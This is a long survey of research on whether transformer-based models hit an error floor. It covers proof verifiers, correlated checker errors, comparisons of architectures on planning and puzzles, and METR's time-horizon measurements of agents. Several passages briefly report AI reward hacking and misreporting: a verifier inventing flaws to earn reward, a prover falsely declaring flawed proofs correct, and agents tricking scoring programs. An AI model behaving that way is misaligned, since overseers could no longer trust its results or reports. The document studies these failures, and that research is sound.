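Larger models can gain more from checking their own work, but their mistakes are also harder to find. *Mind the Gap* (2024) reports that the smallest models could not improve their results by checking them, and that under some checking methods the relative gain from checking grew steadily with the computing power used in training. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judged solutions to difficult mathematics problems. All three found errors more easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them, than in that of the other two. A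 checker therefore has to improve to catch the same share of a better model's errors.

### Training a proof checker together with a prover

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to make the checker improve along with the model whose work it checks. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians scored a model's proofs for contest problems, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for minor flaws and 0 for a fatal flaw. The researchers then trained a language model, the verifier, to predict these scores and describe the flaws. The verifier could earn full reward by correctly guessing a low score and inventing a flaw to justify it, so they trained another model to check whether the reported flaws existed.

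The verifier then supplied the reward for training a prover. At first, the prover tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. Shao and colleagues therefore made the prover assess each of its proofs, with 76% of the reward for the proof and 24% for an accurate assessment, so that correctly reporting a flaw earned more than falsely claiming success. As the prover improved, its subtler errors became new training material for the verifier. In the last two rounds, the system labelled this material by repeated checking, without human annotators.

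For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, or for at most 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the results, and the model fully solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. So a transformer can learn to check its own proofs well enough to make long searches worthwhile, at least on contest problems.

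In results from 2026, the same approach worked on harder mathematics but left more errors. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Aletheia, an agent built on Google's Gemini that generates, checks and revises proofs in a loop. It solved six of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had not yet published. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), an ordinary AI check found the errors in eight of ten invalid research-level proofs. A stricter check of every step rejected all ten but also failed to confirm three of the eleven valid proofs.

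*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with 888 model-written proofs of university mathematics. GPT-5.5 accepted 79% of the valid proofs and 27% of the invalid ones, and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% and 62%. The researchers chose proofs on which a smaller model's verdict varied, so these error rates are higher than they would be on typical proofs. GPT-5.5 also often overlooked a kind of reasoning gap that it seldom left in its own proofs.

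Training improved checking here as well. Kong and colleagues trained a model with 35 billion parameters on proofs that experts had annotated, and tested it on 94 others. With eight checks per proof, it rejected 85% of the invalid proofs and accepted 79% of the valid ones. GPT-5.5's rates on the same proofs were 80% and 63%.

### Three rounds of checking

Repeating a check helps only if a later round can catch errors that an earlier one missed. Suppose the model that succeeds six times in ten writes 1,000 answers, and 400 are wrong. A checker catches 90% of errors in each of three rounds and never rejects a right answer. The table shows how many wrong answers remain under three assumptions. In the middle column, the checker misses the same 12 errors in every round, and its misses on the other 388 are independent from one round to the next.

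| | Independent misses | Partly shared misses | Fully shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| After round 2 | 4 | 14 | 40 |
| After round 3 | 0.4 | 12 | 40 |
| Wrong share of accepted answers | 0.07% | 2% | 6% |

If the rounds miss errors independently, each one cuts the number of wrong answers tenfold, but if they all miss the same errors, the second and third rounds correct nothing more. In the middle case, an error floor of about 12 wrong answers would remain however many rounds followed.

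The difference is greater on open problems, where right answers are rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were right, three rounds of checking that missed errors independently would let through about one wrong answer along with the 10 right ones. If every round missed the same errors, 99 wrong answers would get through, and about nine in ten accepted answers would be wrong.

Real checkers are far from independent. In the test by Kong and colleagues, their trained verifier accepted 23% of the invalid proofs when it checked each one once. When a proof had to pass eight checks, it still accepted 15%. Eight independent checks would have let through fewer than one invalid proof in 100,000.

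Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits how much using several of them helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Faulty answer keys may explain some of this agreement, because they mark two models wrong together when both are right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

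Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a more varied pair of checkers may bring little benefit. If two checkers each miss a share p of errors, and their misses have correlation ρ, they both miss a share

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p at 10%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared misses from 4.2% to 3.3%, while halving p and keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces them to 2.0%. Gorbett and colleagues measured the same drop in correlation when they paired models from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose slightly when they used another method of reading the models' verdicts. Lu and colleagues found that checkers from a different family than the solver had a clearer advantage, both over models checking their own solutions and over other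 checkers from the solver's family. The results may differ because Lu and colleagues had checkers judge solutions that a model had written, whereas Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge the same fixed claims.

A proof checker such as Lean avoids this problem for formal proofs, because it didn't learn from the model's training data. Where the checker has to be another neural network, the mistakes that models miss in common are the best evidence in these studies for an error floor, but they don't show that transformers in particular cause it. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same "architecture" make more similar errors, but they use the word to mean a family of language models, such as Llama, rather than a type of design, such as the transformer. Models also learn from much of the same text, which could give them the same misconceptions whatever their design.

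## Experiments that separate architecture from training

Most experiments so far have tested only transformers, so they can't show whether another design would have done better. Few researchers have compared transformers with a rival design given similar data and computing power, and several of those comparisons suggest that the unreliability comes from the training rather than the architecture.

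### A planning task that two architectures fail

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a route-finding task that should be easy. Several separate paths lead out from a central point. The prompt lists all the links in random order, and the model has to write out the path from the centre to a given endpoint. The simplest method is to trace the path back from the endpoint, because only one link leads into each point, and then reverse it.

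They trained models, including transformers and Mamba (a state-space model without attention), on up to 200,000 of these maps and tested them on new maps of the same shape. All the models fitted the training maps perfectly, but on new maps they did no better than picking a path at random, which is about 20% with five paths.

Bachmann and Nagarajan blame the training procedure. During training, the model predicts each point on the path while it can see the correct points before it, which is called teacher forcing. This makes every step after the first trivial, since the model only has to look up the link that leads on from the previous point. It soon learns this shortcut, after which only the first step requires planning. The model has to learn the whole backward search from that one token, which it gets right only if every step of the search is right. If there were 10 candidate operations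 for each of 5 steps, it would have to find the one correct combination among 100,000, with no credit for being partly right.

To test this explanation, the researchers gave trained models a randomly chosen first step. From there, the models nearly always followed the path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Models trained to write the path backwards solved the task, even when trained from scratch, so the networks could represent and learn a solution. Hiding the earlier points during training, which forced the model to predict the entire path at once, also worked on some of the easier maps.

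This failure differs from the accumulating errors in LeCun's argument because the model goes wrong at the first step. Checking and retrying would also help less, since the model has not learned which path to choose.

Other researchers have since found training methods that work better. In *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025), a version of GPT-2 learned the task on maps of various sizes when its training also required it to predict tokens further ahead. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) looked inside small transformers trained in a similar way and found that they worked backwards from the goal. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) left open whether ordinary next-token training can ever teach the task.

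It is less clear how much this matters outside such puzzles. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that next-token training also teaches models to write stories without planning the ending, but did not test this. Their task does not let the model write out the backward search before it answers, as a reasoning model would.

### Search on larger graphs

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes a broader test, in which the model receives a network of one-way links, a start and a goal, and has to name the next point on a route from the start to the goal. Finding a proof from rules of the form "if A, then B" is the same problem. The researchers generated new examples throughout training, so a shortage of data could not explain a failure.

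The mix of training examples made a large difference. In most random networks the goal is only a step or two away, and models trained on such networks did badly when the goal was further away. With an even mix of distances, a six-layer transformer became almost perfect. The researchers traced its internal calculations and found that each point's position stored a record of the other points reachable from it. Each layer merged these records, so the distance covered could double from one layer to the next. This resembles the method of merging moves in pairs that lets a shallow neural network track many rearrangements of cups, and here the model learned it from the training examples alone.

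But training succeeded less often as the networks of links grew. On networks of up to 31 points, larger models did not consistently need less training. Letting the model write out its search step by step made the task easier to learn, but it still had difficulty as the networks grew. Larger models learned the written search from fewer examples, but each example took so much more computation that they needed more in total.

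Those results fit the cost reading, at least for this kind of training. They don't show that transformers do worse than other architectures, because the researchers didn't train any others for comparison. The models were also tiny, and the researchers suggest that much larger models, looped architectures or a curriculum (training on easy problems before hard ones) might give better results.

Two later proofs support the idea of a curriculum. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a transformer that explores a branching tree. After training on trees one level deep, it masters them but fails on deeper trees, because it has not learned to go back up when it runs out of branches. It learns to do this when trained on trees two levels deep. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves a related result for a two-layer transformer that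 learns from written searches. The proofs show that a suitable order of examples can work, but they do not establish that it works in large models, because both simplify the training by holding parts of the network fixed.

### Reusing the same layers

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) shows the clearest advantage for a different architecture. It compares ordinary transformers with looped ones, which run the same layers several times before producing a token. The models had to combine facts without writing out any intermediate steps. For example, a model that knows who performed "Imagine" and who John Lennon's wife was should be able to name the wife of the song's performer.

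The researchers made up 40,000 facts about 2,000 entities. For 95% of the facts, the training data also included questions that combined them. The other 5% appeared only on their own, and the researchers tested whether models could combine those. A four-layer transformer scored zero, and an eight-layer transformer also scored zero, however long it trained. A looped model that ran four layers twice, using as much computation as the eight-layer transformer, learned to combine the facts.

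Kohli and colleagues attribute the difference to where the facts are stored. An ordinary transformer identifies Lennon in its early layers and has to look up his wife in later ones. If the fact about his wife appeared in training only on its own, the model may have stored it only in the early layers, which have already run by then. A looped model sends "Lennon" through the same layers again and can find the fact there.

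Looped models also handled longer chains than those in their training data. A model trained on chains of up to 12 facts, with eight passes through its layers, could follow chains of 19 when it was allowed more passes at test time. Ordinary transformers with up to 24 layers did not get beyond the lengths they had learned. But too many passes made the looped models less sure of the correct answer, which the researchers call overthinking. In an early version of the experiment, looped models appeared to follow chains of 80 facts, but the researchers found that the last few links were enough to guess the answer and redesigned the data.

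So a change of architecture can remove a failure that more layers and more training do not. The failure is limited to reasoning in a single pass. A model that writes "John Lennon" before continuing sends the name through all its layers again, as a looped model does. Kohli and colleagues add that their models and data are too small and artificial to predict how looped language models would behave at full scale.

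Models can also loop without sharing all their computation in this way. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to feed their internal states back to themselves for several steps before choosing a token, and to predict several later tokens while doing so. These models did substantially better than ordinary ones on mazes and Sudoku. Because the method changes both the computation and the training objective, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

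### Small networks that solve hard puzzles

In June 2025, Wang, Li and colleagues reported in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* that a network with 27 million parameters could solve puzzles on which much larger language models scored zero. Most of the researchers worked at Sapient Intelligence, the company that develops the model. The model, known as HRM, has two modules that repeatedly update each other, one quickly and one slowly, a design they compare to the brain. They argue that transformers are too shallow for such problems and call chain of thought "a crutch".

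*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced the two modules with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM stores a proposed answer and working notes as numbers, and repeatedly improves both. The table compares these models on difficult Sudokus and on finding the shortest path through large mazes. Its last row comes from *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), which tested general-purpose models on the first 50 puzzles of each set.

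| System | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 and o3-mini (2025) | 0% | 0% |
| Small network answering directly | 0% | 0% |
| HRM | 55.0% | 74.5% |
| TRM with attention | 74.7% | 85.3% |
| TRM without attention | 87.4% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (October 2026) | 68% | 26% |

These scores don't show that attention is the obstacle. Removing it from TRM helped with Sudoku but reduced the maze score to zero. Each of HRM's modules is a four-layer transformer, as Jolicoeur-Martineau points out, so HRM isn't a clean alternative to the transformer either. The successful small models all refine an answer repeatedly. *Quantizing Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that TRM solved 84.1% of the Sudokus with shared weights and 69.8% in a control version without them. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that reusing a tiny network prevents it from memorising the training examples,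 but has no theory to explain why this works so well.

The comparison with the language models is also uneven. The small networks can solve only Sudoku and trained on a thousand puzzles, each rearranged in a thousand ways, whereas the language models received the puzzles in a prompt.

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests based on abstract grid puzzles, looked for the source of HRM's performance. In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles from the first test, ARC-AGI-1, compared with the 41% its developers had reported on public ones. When ARC Prize replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else, the transformer scored within about five percentage points of HRM, although HRM used more computation.

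Feeding the answer back into the model for another attempt made a much larger difference. One refinement raised the score by 13 points, and increasing the number of passes from one to eight doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from training with refinement. A model trained that way scored over 15 points higher even when it made only one pass at test time.

Much of the rest came from training on the few solved example grids that come with each test puzzle. When the testers trained HRM only on those from the public test set, it still scored 31%. HRM also needs an identifier for each puzzle, and it must have seen that identifier in training. TRM has the same restriction. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that replacing the identifier with a blank or random one reduced TRM's accuracy to zero. So neither model can take on a new puzzle without further training.

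Companies that sell alternatives to transformers have made stronger claims. In TechRadar's *What Sudoku reveals about the limits of LLMs*, the chief executive of Pathway wrote that reasoning under constraints is "precisely what the transformer architecture cannot do". Pathway says its architecture, BDH, solves 97.4% of the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. The figure comes from internal data, and the company compares it with the 2025 language models' scores of zero.

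In April 2026, *Lattice Deduction Transformers* still recorded 0% for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, but six months later GPT-6 Astra solved 68% of the Sudokus it tried and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 44%. Specialised networks remain more accurate and much cheaper. One in *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) reached 96.1% by trying many solutions in parallel. GPT-6 Astra used an average of 28,000 tokens per puzzle, at an average cost of $1.42. On mazes, the language models' most common mistake was to find a valid path that wasn't the shortest.

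General-purpose models overtook the small networks on the ARC tests by a wide margin. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. As of November 2026, ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% and 95.8%.

### Accurate predictions without the underlying law

A limit could also come from how neural networks learn in general. Keyon Vafa and colleagues examined this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions accurately. Newton explained such orbits with one law, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them:

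F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

To test whether the transformer had learned anything equivalent, the researchers trained it a little further to predict forces and then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The formula they found was not Newton's, and it changed with the sample of solar systems. The model seemed to have learned separate rules of thumb for different cases.

Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias probe gives a trained model a small amount of new data and checks whether the model generalises as if it had learned the true structure of the problem. They also applied the probe to simpler problems, including the board game Othello, and tested recurrent networks and Mamba as well as transformers. The other designs had similar shortcomings, so they aren't specific to attention.

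A model used for research may predict familiar cases well but fail on a question that requires the underlying law. But the training in this experiment rewarded the model only for predicting positions, not for finding a simple law, and gave it no chance to propose a law and test it, as a scientist would.

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues raise a related concern in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), which compares small networks that draw the same picture but were made in different ways. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly chose the images they found interesting and bred variations of them. The researchers trained others to reproduce the finished pictures using gradient descent, the standard method of deep learning. Changing a single weight in a bred network that draws a skull could open or close the mouth, while similar changes in a trained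 network distorted several parts of the picture at once.

The paper describes the trained networks' internal organisation as fractured, because it splits one idea into unconnected pieces, and entangled, because it mixes ideas that ought to be separate. It suggests that this could also hold back creativity and further learning in large models. The networks in the experiment were tiny and had no attention, so the results are evidence about training rather than transformers, and it is still a conjecture that they extend to language models.

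### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reinforcement learning could make models more reliable without letting them solve anything new. Yang Yue and colleagues reached roughly this conclusion in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given many attempts.

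Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. After training, it solves one of them in 90% of attempts and never solves the other. The table shows pass@k averaged over the two problems.

| Attempts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer. But with a verifier and 14 or more attempts, the original model does better, because training has eliminated solutions that the original occasionally found. If this were the general pattern, reinforcement learning would make results more consistent but unusual discoveries less likely.

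Later researchers disagreed. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for longer and on more varied tasks, and found that it solved some problems the original model never solved, however many attempts it made. Xumeng Wen and colleagues argued in 2025 that pass@k overstates the original models' ability, because a model that makes hundreds of attempts at a question with a short numerical answer may get it right through faulty reasoning. When they counted only answers with correct reasoning, the trained models still did better.

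These findings can all be true of the models and training runs studied. The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives almost every text some probability, so in principle the original model could already have written the solution. But if training raises the chance of a proof from one in a billion to one in two, a researcher has gained an ability, whether or not we call it new. Since these experiments compare training methods, not architectures, neither outcome would show a limit specific to transformers.

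### What the leading systems are made of

Published designs have already moved away from the plain transformer. Google described Gemini 2.5 in 2025 as a mixture-of-experts transformer, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. DeepSeek trained its V3 model to predict the next two tokens instead of only the next one, which is a mild form of the remedy for the route-finding failure. In Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, three-quarters of the layers replace standard attention with a mechanism that needs less computation because it keeps a running summary of earlier tokens. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models combine attention with Mamba layers. All of these models still use attention in at least some layers and generate text one token after another.

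Inception's Mercury models depart further. They use a transformer but produce text by diffusion, refining many tokens of a rough draft in parallel. ARC Prize lists Mercury 3 Preview at 88.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 0.17% on the newest test, ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6.2 scored 100%. The systems probably differ greatly in size and training, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of diffusion.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the full designs of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra, for example, loops any of its layers. That makes its successes and failures harder to use as evidence about plain transformers. A fair test would require training a rival design with the same data and computing power as a leading model, and no laboratory has published such a test.

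## Measurements of AI agents on long tasks

Outsiders can measure how leading AI systems change from one generation to the next, even though they cannot train a rival model. If a hidden limit were near, progress on long tasks should slow, or success rates should stop rising somewhere below 100%. The best-known such measurements are METR's time horizons, which cover models released since 2019.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

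METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation times paid professionals, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, as they attempt self-contained tasks that a program can score. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that METR had no usable times for 29% of the 228 tasks in its early 2026 suite and relied on an expert's figure instead.

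An agent then gets the same instructions and makes six runs at each task. METR's staff look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work, and correct those scores. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve for each model, which turns the length of a task into a probability of success:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

In this equation, p is the chance of success on a task of length t, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how much the left side falls each time the length doubles. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the 50% horizon is the length at which the right side is zero. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is the length at which the right side equals the logarithm of 4, about 1.39.

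According to figures collected in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The earlier o3 had horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes. Each model's 80% horizon was about a fifth as long as its 50% horizon.

These figures describe how difficult tasks are, not how long an agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR times people who are new to the problem, so an employee who knows the code would often need less time.

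### Failures that depend on the task

With a constant hazard rate, the 80% horizon would be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for GPT-5. The reported 80% horizon is much shorter, at 25 minutes. Hamilton's typical value of k, 0.6, would give about 21 minutes. The 25-minute figure is an estimate from a fitted curve, not a direct observation, but it is closer to what a hazard rate that falls during a task would give than to what a constant one would.

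One reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. A model's runs at the same task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if only task length mattered and runs were otherwise independent.

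So an agent's failures on these tasks are more like gaps in what it can do than random slips that could happen anywhere. But a gap in one model is weak evidence of a lasting barrier, since horizons grow only because later models solve tasks that earlier ones failed.

### From seven months to less than four

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* announced the measure in March 2025, when the 50% horizon had been doubling about every seven months, or growing by a factor of 3.3 a year. METR warned at the time that agents still could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the larger task set METR adopted in January 2026, put the newer growth rate at a factor of ten a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

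METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November 2026. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, so there is no sign of a slowdown. The research group Epoch AI found that three measures of AI progress had accelerated, but mostly on checkable tasks in programming and mathematics, so the speed-up may not extend to every kind of work.

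The growth rate is much better established than any single model's horizon. In March 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the number literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's task suite had few very long tasks, and the human completion times for many of those were guesses. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

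Estimates for later models are often converted from scores on other tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) cites one such estimate, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models of September 2026. It is calculated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, on the assumption that the earlier relation between this score and METR's horizons still holds.

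*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how far errors in the human times could distort the results. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Including people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount does not change their growth rate. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because the times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest.

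### What the statistical re-analysis changes

METR assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relation from the data. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with length over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with little improvement, but needed much more to increase its horizon tenfold again, to 5 hours.

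Their curves predicted results on tasks not used in the fitting better than METR's type of curve did, on all 12 measures they used. The estimates changed most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the time of GPT-4. Some moved outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they question whether equal steps on METR's chart represent equal gains in ability.

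This matters for predictions about a limit because the suite they studied has no tasks longer than about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether difficulty rises at the same rate beyond that. If it rises more slowly, horizons could increase sharply with little real progress, and if it rises faster, they could stall while models keep improving. Lewis (2026) objects more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement. Without such units, Lewis argues, claims that AI is "hitting the wall" are as hard to support as claims of exponential progress.

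### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

An error rate that is acceptable on a benchmark can be far too high for real work. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Research seldom needs to be that reliable, but a system that works unsupervised for weeks must get each part of its work right far more than 80% of the time.

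METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about two minutes with a constant hazard rate, or half a minute if its fitted curve continued to 99%. Tasks that short are hard to design, and people's times on them are hard to measure accurately. Mistakes in the test would also matter more, because if one task in a hundred had a faulty scoring program, even a perfect agent would score only 99%.

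METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends have been so alike. That is a reasonable guess if failures have the same causes at every success rate. But a small class of errors that progress doesn't reduce would barely affect the 50% and 80% trends.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers work that the company's own researchers delegate to agents. Without human intervention, agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success rates varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

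On longer tasks, agents often succeeded only with help. In six months of OpenAI's data, more than half of the successful tasks that the company estimated would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*.

Naam compares OpenAI's data with the benchmark trend at a success rate of 80%. For the models behind the OpenAI data, horizons converted from the Epoch index are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's real work. The ratio is 41 with similar data from Google. Naam's other comparisons imply that the 80% horizon is only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Between June and October, the horizon at OpenAI also grew much more slowly than expected from the benchmark trend. Naam concludes that the famous charts badly overstate both what AI can do and how fast it improves.

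### Objections to the comparison

Part of the gap comes from the choice of tasks, as Naam recognises. Benchmarks mostly use clear-cut problems that a program can score. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. Newsroom America describes a similar weakness on the judgement tasks in METR's new suite. Nguyen and Fithian cite work by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, who found that, across a broad range of economically relevant tasks, how long a task takes a human was a poor predictor of whether AI would succeed.

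The two sets of data also measure task length differently. METR times people who are new to a task, whereas a researcher at OpenAI knows the code and might need 20 minutes for something that would take a newcomer two hours. An agent would then appear to have a shorter horizon in real work even if it were equally good at both sets of tasks. Researchers also choose what to delegate. If they hand over harder work as agents improve, the success rate for tasks of a given length will understate the progress.

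Another objection, which Naam answers in an addendum, is that some delegated tasks may be impossible. A researcher may ask for a bug fix when the fault lies in another team's system, or for a speed-up that the hardware doesn't allow. If a fifth of all tasks were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any length. With the slope of GPT-5's curve, if about 19% of tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would be 33 times shorter, while the 50% horizon would shrink by less than half.

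OpenAI's figures are compatible with this explanation. A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two and a half hours, about 12 times the 80% horizon that Naam's figures imply. The ratio was about five on METR's tasks. Agents therefore seem to fail some of OpenAI's tasks however short they are. These could be tasks that nobody could do, or that a person would finish easily but agents can't. OpenAI would have to give people a sample of the failed tasks to find out which.

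The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is also uncertain. It uses converted scores rather than METR's own measurements, and the top of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 alone is more than twelve times the bottom, so the factor of 33 could easily be 10 or 100.

Finally, OpenAI and Google may not represent the whole field, because Anthropic's systems could be far ahead. Outsiders can't settle this from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative. But Epoch AI has tested Anthropic's public models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index.

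### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

A time horizon combines ability and reliability in one number. In February 2026, Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure reliability separately. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous, they proposed twelve metrics across four dimensions of reliability.

Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. The main metric takes the success rate p on each task and averages

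(2p − 1)²

over all tasks. Consider again the model with an average score of 60%. If it succeeds six times in ten on every task, its consistency is only 0.04. If it always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the others, its consistency is 1. Three further metrics compare the actions an agent takes, their order, and the time and money it uses.

To measure robustness, the researchers compute their accuracy ratio after rewording the instructions, reordering the fields in a database, or making a tool time out.

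Predictability is whether an agent can tell when it is likely to fail. The researchers ask the agent how confident it is and compare this with the results. They measure calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches its success rate, and how often it gives a higher confidence to a success than to a failure. They also use the Brier score, which combines both. A model that succeeds six times in ten and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which four answers are wrong.

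The fourth dimension, safety, covers how often an agent breaks rules, such as a ban on deleting data, and how much harm this causes. Rabanser and colleagues leave it out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster. An agent that caused the worst kind of harm in 1% of its tasks would still have a safety score of 0.99.

Rabanser and colleagues applied the metrics to 15 models on two benchmarks. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose clearly but overall reliability improved only a little. The leading developers had similar scores, which the researchers describe as an industry-wide plateau. The most urgent weaknesses were in consistency and predictability.

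An error floor would be expected to produce a plateau like this, but the score isn't an error rate. Agents score higher partly for taking the same route every time, which matters to an auditor but not to a mathematician who wants a correct proof. Rabanser and colleagues accept that such consistency may be undesirable in creative work. The main consistency metric can also fall when a model gets better. It is a perfect 1 for a model that never solves a task, 0 for one that solves it half the time, and 1 again only for one that always solves it. Progress can therefore look like stagnation while models are learning to do many new tasks some of the time.

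The results also predate the models of late 2026. OpenAI's data and Hong's test are more recent, but they measure whether agents complete work to a required standard, not whether they repeat their successes or predict their own failures.

### A floor that METR's curves would miss

Steady growth in 50% and 80% horizons is compatible with a permanent error floor. Suppose one agent has a constant hazard rate and a 50% horizon of ten hours. A second agent is the same except that 3% of its attempts fail for a reason that is unrelated to task length and that no later model fixes. The table shows both agents' horizons now and after three doublings, which would take about 11 months at the recent pace.

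| Success rate | No floor, now | No floor, later | 3% floor, now | 3% floor, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 80 hours | 9.6 hours | 76 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 26 hours | 2.8 hours | 22 hours |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 70 minutes | none | none |

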